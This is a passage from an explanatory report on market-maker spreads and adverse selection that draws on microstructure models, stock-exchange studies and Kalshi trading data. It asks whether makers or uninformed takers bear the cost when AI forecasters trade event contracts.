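So far we have assumed that uninformed traders trade whatever the cost, but some would stop if it became too expensive. Those traders were covering the makers' losses, and the takers who remain are more likely to be informed. Makers then have to widen the spread, which causes more people to leave.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 takers are AI forecasters that are right 70% of the time. Suppose each of the 80 uninformed takers gets some benefit from trading, such as enjoyment or insurance, and trades only if that benefit is larger than the half-spread. The table shows each round of the market, first with benefits spread evenly between 0 and 20 cents per contract, then between 0 and 10 cents.

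| Round | Half-spread, benefits up to 20 cents | Uninformed takers gone | Half-spread, benefits up to 10 cents | Uninformed takers gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 cents | 20% | 4.0 cents | 40% |
| 2 | 4.8 cents | 24% | 5.9 cents | 59% |
| 3 | 4.9 cents | 25% | 7.6 cents | 76% |
| 4 | 5.0 cents | 25% | 10.1 cents | All |

With the larger benefits, the market settles at a half-spread of 5 cents and loses a quarter of its uninformed takers. With the smaller benefits, it closes. The market closes abruptly as the benefits shrink. It can just survive with a half-spread of 8 cents if the largest benefit is 12.8 cents, but no spread lets makers break even if the largest benefit is any smaller.

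Uninformed takers who leave are also worse off, and nobody gains what they lose. In the market that survives, the 60 uninformed takers who stay pay $3.00 to the AI forecasters, and the 20 who leave give up benefits worth 50 cents in total. In the market that closes, the 80 uninformed takers lose benefits worth $4.00 and the AI forecasters make nothing.

Glosten and Milgrom found the same kind of collapse on one side of a market. In their example, a share is worth either $1 or $11. If the chance of $11 is one in five and 30% of customers know which it is, no selling price lets the maker break even, although the maker can still buy. A closed market stays closed until the insiders leave or their information comes out some other way, because trading is how that information gets into the price. A prediction market also produces no forecasts while it is closed.

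The spread can also depend on what traders expect it to be. Vives describes a version of the model by Dow (2004) in which uninformed traders choose how much to trade. The same market can settle at a narrow or a wide spread, because these traders trade more when they expect a narrow spread, which keeps it narrow, and less when they expect a wide one, which keeps it wide.

If uninformed traders will pay any price, market makers can always find one that covers their losses, so people who love betting keep a market open at their own expense. Glosten and Milgrom also note that everyone could be better off if the maker lost money on some trades and recovered it on others. A maker with no competitors could do that, and so could a sponsor willing to pay for the early losses.

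### Where these models would fail

Competition between makers keeps the spread at the break-even level. If a lone maker could charge a half-spread of 10 cents instead of 4, the 80 uninformed takers would lose $8, assuming they all stayed. The AI forecasters would get only $2 of that, and the maker would keep $6. A wide spread therefore doesn't prove that AI forecasters are taking the money.

Kalshi's whole-cent prices can also break the link between what makers lose and what takers pay, by keeping the spread wider than makers' losses require. The spread is at least 1 cent, so takers pay at least half a cent. That covers makers' losses to AI forecasters who are right 70% of the time, as long as those forecasters are no more than 2.5% of takers. Below that share, the AI forecasters' profit reduces makers' earnings, and uninformed takers pay the same as before.

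Makers in the model also know how many AI forecasters there are and how good they are. Real makers may find out by losing money. Until they find out, they keep their old prices and bear the losses themselves.

Glosten and Milgrom show that a maker with a cost on every trade, such as a fee, adds it to both prices. A fee of 1 cent per contract would widen the half-spread in the example from 4 cents to 5. The uninformed takers would then lose $4.00, $3.00 to the AI forecasters and $1.00 to the exchange.

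Kyle's model has different weaknesses. Its makers see the total order before they set a price, while makers in an order book post prices first, and someone may accept those prices before the makers can change them. The model's simple price rule also assumes that asset values follow a bell curve. Monteiro and Tourky note that the price rule is strongly curved for an asset with only two possible values, such as an event contract. The dollar amounts above are therefore approximations.

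Both models treat the AI forecaster as a taker, but it can post offers too. *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (2026) examines this case and finds that the usual reasoning does not apply, because an informed maker competes with its rivals for customers and never accepts their offers. Suppose the true chance of Yes is 70% and ordinary makers are buying Yes at 46 cents and selling at 54. An AI forecaster offers to buy at 50. Uninformed sellers now go to the AI forecaster and get 4 cents more than before, though still less than the contract is worth. The ordinary makers are left with only the buyers and lose 16 cents on every contract they sell.

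Finally, the models assume makers who can take any position and don't mind risk. Such a maker can break even by selling at 54 cents whether or not the position is closed, because the price is right on average. Real makers have limited money, and informed orders tend to arrive on the same side, so positions build up. In the simulations of *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), makers lost money when the price suddenly moved back toward the true value and they could not sell their positions quickly enough. Contrary to what the break-even formula would suggest, their profits tended to rise as more of the market became informed, because prices were then easier to predict.

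An event contract makes this risk larger because it ends at either $0 or $1. In *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, Feil and Nendel (2026) calculate how a maker should set prices when positions may still be open at the end. A maker who holds many Yes contracts lowers both its buying and selling prices, to attract buyers and put off sellers. In their simulations, this pricing greatly reduced the maker's risk and gave up only a small part of the expected profit. Uninformed traders would then pay for the makers' caution as well as for the AI forecasters' profits. Market makers in stocks can usually resell their shares within the day, whereas Bartlett and O'Hara found that most makers on an event-contract exchange hold their contracts until the event settles. The stock market is therefore a fairer place to test the break-even spread.

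## What does evidence from stock markets show?

If makers recover their losses to informed traders from everyone else, the cost of trading should include a charge for those losses. Economists have looked for this charge in stock exchange records, and have studied which investors pay and how costs changed when machines took over much of the trading. The newest records date from 2015, before anyone traded with a language model, so they concern informed traders and trading bots in general.

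### Splitting the spread

Makers have ordinary costs, such as clearing fees and the risk of holding shares, and they also lose money to informed traders. A charge for ordinary costs raises the price when someone buys, but that increase disappears when someone sells. When a trade carries information, part of the price change is permanent because makers have learned something about the share's value.

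For a purchase at price *p*, researchers compare the midpoint *m* at the time of the trade with the midpoint *m′* a few minutes later:

$$p - m = (p - m') + (m' - m)$$

The left side, the effective half-spread, is what the taker paid above the midpoint. The last term is the price impact, an estimate of the maker's loss from adverse selection. The remaining term is the realized spread, which is the maker's revenue if it can close its position at the new midpoint. The signs reverse for a sale. Suppose a taker buys a rain contract at 60 cents when the midpoint is 58, and five minutes later the midpoint is 59.5. The taker paid 2 cents above the midpoint, of which 1.5 cents was price impact and half a cent was realized spread.

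Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Estimating the Components of the Bid/Ask Spread*, estimated the split for shares on the New York Stock Exchange. They modelled the change in price from one trade to the next as

$$\Delta P_t = c\,(Q_t - Q_{t-1}) + z\,Q_t V_t + e_t$$

Here *Q* is +1 if the taker bought and −1 if the taker sold, *V* is the size of the trade in thousands of shares, and *e* is the effect of public news. *c* is the temporary part of the spread, and *z* is the permanent part per thousand shares. The records did not show whether the taker in each trade bought or sold, so Glosten and Harris considered every possible sequence of purchases and sales and gave more weight to those that fitted the prices better.

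The data covered 800 trades per stock, starting in December 1981. In the 20 stocks studied most closely, buying and then selling 1,000 shares cost an average of 7.5 cents per share, compared with 31 cents per share for 10,000 shares. The permanent part was about a third of the cost of the smaller trade and 85% of the cost of the larger one. This fits the theory that informed traders prefer large trades, so market makers charge more for large orders. In a wider sample of 250 stocks, the estimated permanent part was positive for 222 and statistically significant for 170.

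The permanent part was smaller for companies with more outside shareholders, who probably do more of the uninformed trading. It was not reliably larger for companies where insiders owned more of the shares. Glosten and Harris suggest that makers may be protecting themselves mainly from people with better analysis, not from legally defined insiders. If so, the charge would also apply to an AI forecaster that uses public information.

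These results support the idea that makers charge for adverse selection, but they do not show what the spread would have been without informed traders, and a wide spread can have other causes. *Dealer versus auction markets* (Huang and Stoll, 1996) compared shares on NASDAQ, where dealers set the prices, with matched shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Trading cost twice as much on NASDAQ, and differences in adverse information did not explain the gap. According to *The Nasdaq-AMEX Merger*, Bessembinder and Kaufman (1997) also found higher costs on NASDAQ in data from 1994, with the largest gap for small and medium-sized companies. Someone who saw only the spreads might have wrongly concluded that informed traders were taking money that dealers were keeping.

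### Informed traders choose their moment

The split can also miss informed trading altogether. In the United States, an investor who buys more than 5% of a company and may try to influence it has to file a Schedule 13D, which lists the investor's recent trades. In *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015) used these filings to find the days when activist investors were buying. Activists are well-informed buyers because they know they are about to press for changes at the company.

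On days when activists bought shares, their buying pushed prices up, but the standard measures of adverse selection were lower than on other days. Collin-Dufresne and Fos had reported this in a 2012 working paper. The pattern appeared in Kyle's λ, in a common estimate of the probability of informed trading, and in a ratio of price changes to the amount traded.

One reason activists can seem to make trading cheaper is that they buy when it is already cheap. Suppose the price impact of an ordinary trade is 3 cents on quiet days and 1 cent on busy days, and an activist's buying adds 1 cent. If the activist buys on every busy day and no quiet ones, the impact is 2 cents on days when it buys and 3 cents on the others. Trading looks cheaper when the activist buys, even though its buying doubles the price impact on those days.

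The other explanation is that activists use standing orders, which makes them makers. Suppose an informed trader in the rain market offers to buy at 56 cents when the midpoint is 58. An uninformed taker sells at 56, and the midpoint later rises to 65. The effective half-spread is 2 cents, the realized spread is 9 cents and the price impact is −7 cents. The maker was the informed trader, and the taker sold for 9 cents less than the later midpoint, but these figures make it look as if the maker faced no adverse selection and charged a lot for its services.

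A narrow spread or a low price impact does not show that AI forecasters are harmless, because an AI forecaster can wait for a busy hour and post its own offers, as activist investors do. A better test would compare markets where the number of informed traders changed for reasons unrelated to trading costs, or trace money from account to account.

### Where Taiwan's losses went

In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009) used the complete trading history of every investor in Taiwan. Trading reduced the annual return on individuals' combined portfolio by 3.8 percentage points. The losses equaled 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product, or 2.8% of personal income. Institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year from trading, and foreign institutions received nearly half of the institutions' profits.

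Almost all of individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which are priced to trade at once and make the trader a taker. Institutions made money on both aggressive orders and passive ones, which wait for someone to accept them.

However, about two-thirds of the 3.8 points that individuals lost went to brokers and the government as commissions and transaction taxes, rather than to institutions. Roughly a quarter was trading losses, meaning the shares individuals bought did worse than the shares they sold.

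The study compares trading with not trading, so it cannot show whether a particular person would have lost less if institutions had stayed out of the market. William Wang's law of conservation implies, however, that individuals as a group would have had no trading losses if they had traded only with each other, though they would still have paid commissions and taxes.

This comparison leaves out any benefits that institutions bring, such as more accurate prices or someone to trade with in a crisis. It also removes all institutions, not just the informed ones. It still contradicts the strongest form of the claim that informed trading leaves others no worse off, unless institutions' gains came entirely from something other than better information.

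### Machines as makers

The best evidence on trading bots comes from a change at the New York Stock Exchange in 2003. Clerks had been typing in the best buying and selling prices by hand. The exchange began publishing them automatically, which gave bots much faster information. It switched six large stocks in January and more than 200 others over the next two months, and finished in May.

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used this schedule to separate the effect of bots from other changes in the market by comparing stocks that had already switched with stocks that had not on the same day. They could not see which orders came from bots, so they used the number of electronic messages relative to the amount traded to estimate bot activity. Most of the variation in this measure came from posting and cancelling offers, so it mainly tracks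 bots that act as makers.

Spreads on large companies' shares narrowed when algorithmic trading increased. In an earlier draft, Hendershott and colleagues (2007) reported that electronic messages rose by about 50% in the most active stocks as the exchange made the switch. They also found that, for the largest companies, a typical increase in algorithmic trading reduced the price impact by about 1.2 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with an average effective half-spread of about 3.6 basis points.

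Hendershott and colleagues found that makers' revenue per trade rose, though they had expected competition between bots to reduce it. Takers still paid less in total because price impact fell by more than makers' revenue rose. A likely reason is that bots could change an offer as soon as related prices moved, before an informed trader accepted it. Makers then lost less to informed takers and shared the savings with everyone else. The 2007 draft suggests that makers kept some of the savings because good algorithms took time to build, so the earliest ones had few rivals.

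The exchange's own market makers, called specialists, took part in a smaller share of trading in the largest companies. Those most likely to have lost from this change were therefore specialists and traders who had profited from outdated prices, while ordinary takers gained.

For smaller companies, the study found no reliable effect on spreads. Most of them made the switch on the same day in May, which left few stocks to compare, so this is weak evidence that bots made no difference. Still, the study's favorable results come from large, heavily traded companies.

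### Races for outdated offers

Bots can also make trading more expensive by accepting offers before makers can withdraw them. Suppose a maker is offering shares at 1,000 pence when a related price jumps in Chicago, and everyone can see that the shares are now worth 1,003. Nine other fast firms try to buy at 1,000 while the maker tries to cancel. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so only the first to arrive succeeds. If all ten firms are equally fast, the maker loses 3 pence per share in nine races out of ten.

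Economists call this latency arbitrage. It differs from the informed trading in Glosten and Milgrom's model because nobody in the race needs private information or a better forecast. But the maker has to recover the loss in the same way. If it loses 3 pence a share once for every 20 ordinary trades of the same size, it has to earn an extra 0.15 pence a share on each of those 20.

Ordinary exchange data omit failed attempts, so they do not show the races. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used every message, about 2.2 billion, that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest companies over nine weeks in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to accept or cancel offers in the same stock, at the same price and almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

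A typical stock among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner's message arrived 5 to 10 millionths of a second before the next one. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these stocks, or 44% with the broadest definition. The average race was worth about £2. Aquilina and colleagues found that the winner lost money in roughly one race in five, judged by the price a second later.

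Six firms won 82% of the races. They took about 80% of the shares traded in races but supplied only 42%, so on balance they took money from the other participants. Makers, even the fastest, lost money on average in races and made a little on other trades. One would expect this pattern if ordinary takers were paying for makers' losses.

The races cost 0.53 basis points when spread across all trading outside them, or about 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. The average effective spread was just over 3 basis points. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17% if makers passed on the savings. They think the cost of the races is too small for ordinary households to worry about but meaningful for large investors. They estimate that races cost about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, but they extrapolate from nine weeks on one exchange, and other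 assumptions give estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

The New York and London results can both be right because they make different comparisons.

| | Hendershott and colleagues | Aquilina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Market | New York, 2002–2003 | London, 2015 |
| Main activity of the bots | Posting and cancelling offers | Racing to accept or cancel outdated offers |
| Comparison | Stocks with automatic price updates and stocks still waiting for them | A market with races and the same market without them |
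| Cost to takers | Fell as algorithmic trading increased, for large companies | Would fall by 17% without races |

Bots can make trading cheaper than it was when clerks typed in the prices, but races to trade first keep it more expensive than it needs to be. Both results depend on what the bots do and what the market would be like without them, so neither establishes whether bots are good or bad for the market overall.

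### Auctions instead of races

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attribute the problem to the exchange's rule of handling messages one at a time. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them at a single price.

In the example above, the maker would have until the end of the period to cancel its offer. Being a hundred-thousandth of a second slower would matter only if the news arrived in the last moments, which would happen about one time in 10,000 if news arrives at random. If the maker failed to cancel, the nine buyers would bid against each other and push the price toward 1,003 pence. The maker would then sell at about the right price, and none of the buyers would profit from being first.

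Batch auctions are aimed at bots that are merely fast, and they don't remove the advantage of a better forecast. If an AI forecaster spends five minutes on research and concludes that a contract is worth 70 cents instead of 60, a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters. In theory, auctions can work less well when some traders have private information, because market makers may charge more than their break-even price despite competing with each other. Letting traders make their orders depend on the imbalance between buy and sell orders would solve that problem.

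### What carries over to event contracts

The Taiwan study's accounting method applies most directly to event-contract exchanges. Researchers could divide an exchange's accounts into people and machines and add up what each group won or lost. They would have to count fees separately, since in Taiwan more money went to fees and taxes than to the winning traders.

The lesson about races also applies wherever an exchange handles orders one at a time and news reaches everyone at once, such as when a team scores in a football match or when the price of the same event changes on another exchange. Bots could also help makers most in these cases, because they can cancel outdated offers quickly. When an event depends on scattered evidence, as a court ruling does, a maker's bot may have no price or score to follow. Many event contracts also trade lightly, more like the shares of smaller New York companies,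 for which the evidence of cheaper trading is weak.

The sizes of the effects in stock markets do not carry over to Kalshi, where the minimum half-spread on a 50-cent contract is 1% of its price, or about 30 times the average effective spread in the London study.

A shareholder may have to sell shares to pay for a house, and will pay the spread to do so. Few people need to trade event contracts, so high trading costs are more likely to drive uninformed traders out of those markets than out of stock markets.

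Event contracts have one advantage over stocks, which is that they settle, so researchers can wait for the result and calculate exactly what each side made, even if the informed trader used a standing order. In a stock market, the midpoint five minutes later is only an estimate of the share's true value, and a maker may not be able to trade at it.

A single result is very noisy. A contract with a 60% chance pays either $1 or nothing, so the standard deviation of its payoff is 49 cents. If makers lose an average of 1 cent per contract, it would take about 9,600 independent events to distinguish that loss from zero at the usual confidence level. A million trades on one election count as only one event, because they all depend on the same result.

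## Do spreads on Kalshi cover losses to informed traders?

Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, from July 2021 to March 2026, and used the settled results to work out what each side made. Kalshi also records which side of each trade was the taker, which Glosten and Harris had to infer for stocks. Spreads on Kalshi are too narrow to cover makers' losses to traders who know the outcome, but makers still profit because many takers pay too much for Yes.

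### Markets where a few people know the answer

The trades cover 478,167 markets, Kalshi's term for individual yes-or-no questions. Bartlett and O'Hara compared "single-name" markets, which concern one person or company, with "broad-based" markets, which concern inflation, interest rates, stock indexes or cryptocurrency prices. A few insiders may know the answer to a single-name question, such as whether an executive will say a certain word on an earnings call, but nobody is likely to have decisive private information about a broad-based one. Single-name markets had 260 million contracts traded, compared with 4.0 billion in broad-based markets.

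If informed traders are more active in single-name markets, orders there should move prices further. To test this, Bartlett and O'Hara divided each market's trading into five-minute intervals and estimated

$$\Delta \log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + \lambda\,Q + e$$

Here *Q* is the number of Yes contracts that takers bought minus the number of No contracts they bought, and λ is the price impact. The left side is the change in the log-odds of the price, which gives more weight to a one-cent move at 5 cents than at 50 because it is a bigger change of opinion.

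Price impact in broad-based markets was roughly half that in single-name markets, and the difference was statistically significant after adjusting for trading volume and price (t = 10.88). Almost all of the price impact was permanent, and the temporary part was statistically significant in only 7% of markets.

Because Kalshi contracts settle, researchers can also check which orders were on the winning side, which they can't do with stocks. In single-name markets, winning orders moved prices about 15 times as much per contract as losing orders. This is good evidence that some of the traders who placed winning orders were informed.

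Price impact alone would be weaker evidence of informed trading. Kalshi's weather markets have the highest price impact of any category, although nobody knows tomorrow's temperature in advance. When trading at middling prices leaned heavily toward Yes, these markets settled Yes 39.7% of the time, compared with 65.8% when it leaned heavily toward No. Bartlett and O'Hara suggest that weather traders all react to the same public forecast and push the price too far. A group of bots following one forecast could do the same and look like informed traders.

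### How far a 3-cent half-spread goes

The average effective half-spread in the data is about 3 cents. Suppose the price is 50 cents and a fraction *a* of takers know the outcome. The maker loses 50 cents on each contract it trades with them and earns the half-spread *h* on every contract, so it breaks even only if

$$h \ge a\,(100 - P)$$

where *P* is the price in cents. If 20% of takers know the outcome, the maker needs a half-spread of 10 cents. A half-spread of 3 cents covers only 3/50, or 6%.

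This is the Glosten–Milgrom break-even spread when informed traders are always right. AI forecasters working from public information are sometimes wrong. If they pick the right side of a 50-cent contract 70% of the time, they gain 20 cents per contract before paying the spread. Collecting 3 cents per contract from every taker covers makers' losses to them until they make up 15% of takers. Makers therefore lose much less per contract to an AI forecaster than to an insider.

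The main reason for the shortfall is probably that informed traders can know more about what a Kalshi contract is worth than about what a stock is worth. An insider may know that a share is worth 5% more than its price, but the students who heard about Jeff Bezos's plans knew that a Yes contract selling for 70 cents was probably worth nothing. Bartlett and O'Hara instead attribute the shortfall to makers holding their contracts until settlement, where a stock dealer would sell within the day and lose only a few cents. But as they note, a maker who closes a position after the informed orders arrive does so at a price that already reflects the news, and takes most of the loss then.

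### Takers who overpay for Yes

Makers can also earn money from uninformed takers who choose the overpriced side. With *k* for the average amount those takers overpay on top of the spread, and ℓ for the maker's average loss on an informed contract, Bartlett and O'Hara's break-even condition is

$$h + (1-a)\,k \ge a\,\ell$$

If 20% of takers know the outcome, the half-spread is 3 cents, and makers lose 50 cents per contract to informed takers before counting the half-spread (ℓ), then makers must earn at least 8.75 cents per contract from the other takers, on top of the half-spread, to break even (*k*). If the 20% are instead AI forecasters who are right 70% of the time, ℓ is 20 cents and *k* has to be only 1.25 cents.

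Takers on Kalshi overpay. Yes contracts in single-name markets cost an average of 4.5 cents more than they turned out to be worth, and the excess appeared at every price level. In broad-based markets, the average excess was 0.2 cents. The *Wall Street Journal*, which Bartlett and O'Hara cite, examined more than 35,000 Kalshi markets on whether someone would say a certain word. In those markets, Yes contracts priced at 50 cents paid out about 40% of the time, and the average Yes buyer lost about 11% of their stake.

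Makers' results at settlement, before fees, were as follows.

| | Single-name | Broad-based |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' average profit per contract | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |
| Contracts on which the maker won | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Average win | 16.34 cents | 24.21 cents |
| Average loss | 23.13 cents | 26.59 cents |
| Win rate needed to break even | 58.6% | 52.3% |

Makers won 63.4% of the time, but they had to win 58.6% of the time to break even because their average loss was larger than their average win. They still earned more than twice as much per contract in markets with more informed trading, the opposite of what one would expect if losses to informed traders were reducing their profits.

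Breaking the single-name results down by what the taker bought shows whose money it was.

| Takers' total result, single-name markets | Market settled No | Market settled Yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takers who bought Yes | −$18.22 million | +$8.31 million | −$9.91 million |
| Takers who bought No | +$11.97 million | −$6.65 million | +$5.32 million |

Yes buyers lost $9.91 million, about 7 cents per contract. Makers kept $4.58 million of it and paid the other $5.32 million to takers who bought No. Some of these No buyers were informed, but not all had to be, since anyone who bought No at random in markets where Yes was overpriced would have gained on average. The $5.32 million is therefore not an estimate of informed traders' profits.

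Optimism among takers explains the high price of Yes better than makers protecting themselves from informed traders does. The economist Hyun Song Shin showed in the early 1990s that a bookmaker with no competitors will shorten the odds on long shots to protect itself from insiders, which makes long shots overpriced even if bettors have no bias. If makers on Kalshi were doing something similar, the high price of Yes would be a charge for informed trading. But a maker protecting itself would make both sides expensive, and takers who bought No came out ahead. Makers also paid too much when they bought Yes.

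A maker who only sold Yes would have earned the whole $9.91 million, more than twice what makers earned in total. But its results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and all of the worst 20% of markets settled Yes. This risk may explain why other traders haven't sold enough Yes to eliminate the excess. Makers who also buy Yes have a hedge against those cases.

Competition has not reduced the bias so far. In 2023 and most of 2024, makers in single-name markets won about as often as expected from the overall shares of Yes purchases and Yes outcomes. By early 2026, their win rate was 10 to 18 percentage points higher than expected. Bartlett and O'Hara think optimistic takers are arriving faster than people willing to take the other side.

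### Bezos and Netflix

Makers finished the Bezos market with a profit of $29,274 despite the insiders, though they lost money early on, when the students were trading. Takers bought about 518,000 Yes contracts, at an average of 19 cents, and about 370,000 No contracts. The Yes buyers lost about $98,000, of which about $69,000 went to the No buyers.

This market partly supports the claim that informed trading helps later traders. Most of the Yes buyers evidently arrived after the price had fallen from its early peak, and they lost less per contract than they would have at the opening price of 62 cents. In a similar market, on whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend the Super Bowl, the price stayed near 77 cents until the day of the game. Takers paid an average of 29 cents for Yes, and makers earned $1.18 million. Two markets are too few to show that the insiders caused the difference,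 but the pattern is consistent with insiders lowering the price for later optimists and cutting into makers' profit.

Makers did worse on a market about whether anyone would say "Warner Bros" in a Netflix earnings interview in January 2026. About three minutes in, a co-chief executive said "Warner Brothers", and the price of Yes jumped to about 90 cents. Some traders realised that Kalshi's rules required the exact phrase. Over the next 40 minutes, takers bought 210,000 No contracts and 71,000 Yes contracts, and the price of Yes fell below 40 cents. Makers lost $85,407 during the interview and $75,754 over the life of the market.

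Traders could profit from the Netflix market without inside information because the interview and the rules were both public. They only had to compare the two carefully and quickly, which a language model connected to a live transcript could do within seconds. AI forecasters could therefore make markets like this one more common.

To see how often makers are in this position, Bartlett and O'Hara divided trading into blocks of $500 and measured how one-sided the previous 20 blocks had been. They used only prices between 30 and 70 cents, because nearly all trading becomes one-sided once the outcome is obvious. In single-name markets, makers earned an average of $36 to $46 per block in the four least one-sided fifths of the data, but lost $12 in the most one-sided fifth and $68 at the very extreme. In broad-based markets, one-sided trading did not predict makers' losses.

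Makers' losses to informed traders come mostly in bursts. A maker who watches for one-sided orders can withdraw during a burst, which leaves other takers with fewer offers and worse prices while it lasts.

### Who would pay for one more AI forecaster?

As long as makers earn more from uninformed takers than they lose to informed ones, an extra AI forecaster can profit at makers' expense without raising anyone's trading costs. Once that surplus is gone, makers have to widen the spread, lose money or leave the market.

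Suppose the half-spread is 3 cents, uninformed takers overpay by another 2 cents on average, and AI forecasters gain 20 cents per contract before the spread. The table shows makers' profit if they don't change their prices, and the half-spread they need to earn a given minimum profit.

| AI forecasters' share of contracts | Makers' profit at a 3-cent half-spread | Half-spread if makers only need to break even | Half-spread if makers need 2 cents for their risk |
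|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 cents | 3.0 cents | 3.0 cents |
| 10% | 2.8 cents | 3.0 cents | 3.0 cents |
| 20% | 0.6 cents | 3.0 cents | 4.4 cents |
| 30% | −1.6 cents | 4.6 cents | 6.6 cents |

If makers only need to break even, takers pay nothing extra until AI forecasters account for about 23% of contracts. If makers need 2 cents per contract to make the risk worthwhile, takers start paying extra at about 14%.

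Kalshi's makers have a smaller margin than the makers in this example. If they lose 10 cents on each contract an AI forecaster trades, then 19 such contracts for every 100 existing ones would use up their whole margin of 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets. In broad-based markets, 8 would be enough.

Who bears the cost depends on whether makers could give up that profit and keep trading. Bartlett and O'Hara compare makers to insurers, and an insurer needs some profit in return for its risk. Makers' risk is large. They earned an average of $306 per single-name market, with a standard deviation of $10,931. Their profit stayed between about 1 and 3 cents per contract while trading in single-name markets grew from 0.3 million to more than 80 million contracts a month. Bartlett and O'Hara take this as a sign that the arrangement is robust, but profit would also stay in a narrow range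 if competition held it at the minimum that makers will accept. Makers would then have no profit to spare, and takers would start paying for an extra AI forecaster almost immediately.

Spreads offer a partial test of whether makers absorb all the losses to informed traders. If they do, takers should pay no more to trade in single-name markets than in broad-based ones. Across all trades with usable quotes, there was no reliable difference. But Bartlett and O'Hara had quotes only from the start of each hour, and these covered only about 7% of trades. A quote is a poor guide to the price 50 minutes later. When they kept only trades within five minutes of a quote, the half-spread was 0.73 cents wider in single-name markets, or 1.23 cents wider when markets with more trades were given more weight. Both differences were statistically significant.

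Takers therefore seem to pay about a cent more per contract where informed trading is heavier, so makers do not seem to absorb the whole cost. That cent is small next to the 7 cents that Yes buyers lost on average. It also comes from comparing different kinds of market, and nobody has measured how spreads change within a market when AI forecasters enter it.

Averages may also hide costs that fall on slow traders. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) suggests that professional market makers and automated trading could narrow the usual spread while slower takers get worse prices just after news, such as an inflation report. This is still a hypothesis, because Dalen tested the method on simulated data.

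AI forecasters can also reduce the overpayment for Yes that keeps makers in business. One that notices the bias will buy No, which lowers the price of Yes.

### The cushion depends on the topic

Bartlett and O'Hara found the largest Yes bias in the markets they chose to study for insider risk, which make up only a small part of Kalshi. The average excess price of Yes was 3.1 cents in entertainment, 1.3 in sports, 1.1 in politics and 1.0 in weather.

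*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that the direction of pricing errors also varies by topic. At a price of 75 cents, political contracts on Kalshi paid out about 89% of the time and weather contracts about 69%. Political favourites are too cheap, and whoever buys the long shot overpays, whether it is Yes or No. An AI forecaster could profit by buying political favourites, at the expense of makers and the people backing long shots.

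Sports contracts matter most because they account for most of the trading. Their Yes bias is only about a cent, so makers may earn little to cover losses to better-informed traders, unless takers lose money to makers in other ways.

### How much do takers lose overall?

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), a study of 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, also found that takers do worse than makers. The average return, after takers' fees, was −9.64% for makers and −31.46% for takers. Buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts priced above 50 cents made a small profit.

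Both makers and takers can have negative average returns before fees because these averages count every contract equally, however much it cost. Suppose an event has a 3% chance and one person buys Yes for 5 cents while another buys No for 95. On average, the first loses 2 cents, or 40% of the price, and the second gains 2 cents, or about 2%. The average return is −19%, although the 2-cent loss and gain cancel out. The percentages are useful for comparing makers with takers but do not measure how much money changed hands.

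Bürgi and colleagues also show that takers can do worse than makers without any informed trading. In their model, people with the strongest opinions become takers, accepting a worse price to avoid missing the trade. With modest disagreement and a slight tendency to overestimate small chances, the model produces losses like those on Kalshi. So a gap between makers' and takers' returns is not evidence that the money is going to informed traders.

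Becker (2025), in *Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets*, called the extra cost of Yes contracts an "Optimism Tax". He found that takers lost an average of 1.12% and makers gained the same. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*, quotes these figures and points out that the pattern was reversed in Kalshi's early days, before it had institutional makers. The first of these, the trading firm Susquehanna, joined in April 2024. However, Bartlett and O'Hara's figures for single-name markets did not turn clearly in makers' favour until late 2024, around the time election contracts brought in many new users. The new users are at least as likely as the institutions to explain the change.

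The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) gives the largest estimate of losses. It uses more than 400 million trades, worth over $32 billion, from July 2021 to 15 May 2026. It counts every taker as an ordinary user and calculates that takers lost $583.5 million, or about 1.8% of the money traded. Sports accounted for $371.6 million of this, and complex contracts, mostly combinations of several bets, for more than $100 million.

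The $583.5 million is a reasonable estimate of takers' combined net losses, but not of what ordinary people lost. An AI forecaster that accepts a standing offer is also a taker, and its winnings offset some of the other takers' losses in the total. Takers who lost money therefore lost more than $583.5 million altogether. The figure also leaves out makers, some of whom are individuals with small accounts. The Roosevelt Institute could not take the analysis further because Dune, the company that had published the trading data, closed public access in May and began charging $40,000 for it.

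According to Futurism's *Getting Hosed*, a Kalshi spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company has 2.9 unprofitable users for every profitable one. That means about three in four users are unprofitable, but the ratio doesn't show how much they lost or to whom.

Fees complicate all these comparisons. For most of its history, Kalshi charged takers 0.07 × *p* × (1 − *p*) dollars per contract, where *p* is the price in dollars. At 50 cents this is 1.75 cents, close to the 1.91 cents that makers earned in single-name markets and about twice what they earned in broad-based ones. Bartlett and O'Hara's figures exclude fees, so takers did worse than those figures suggest. Makers may have done worse as well, because Kalshi began charging them on some markets in April 2025. Commissions and taxes made up most of what individuals lost in Taiwan, and a large part of the losses on Kalshi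 may similarly go to the exchange instead of to better traders.

### Who are the makers?

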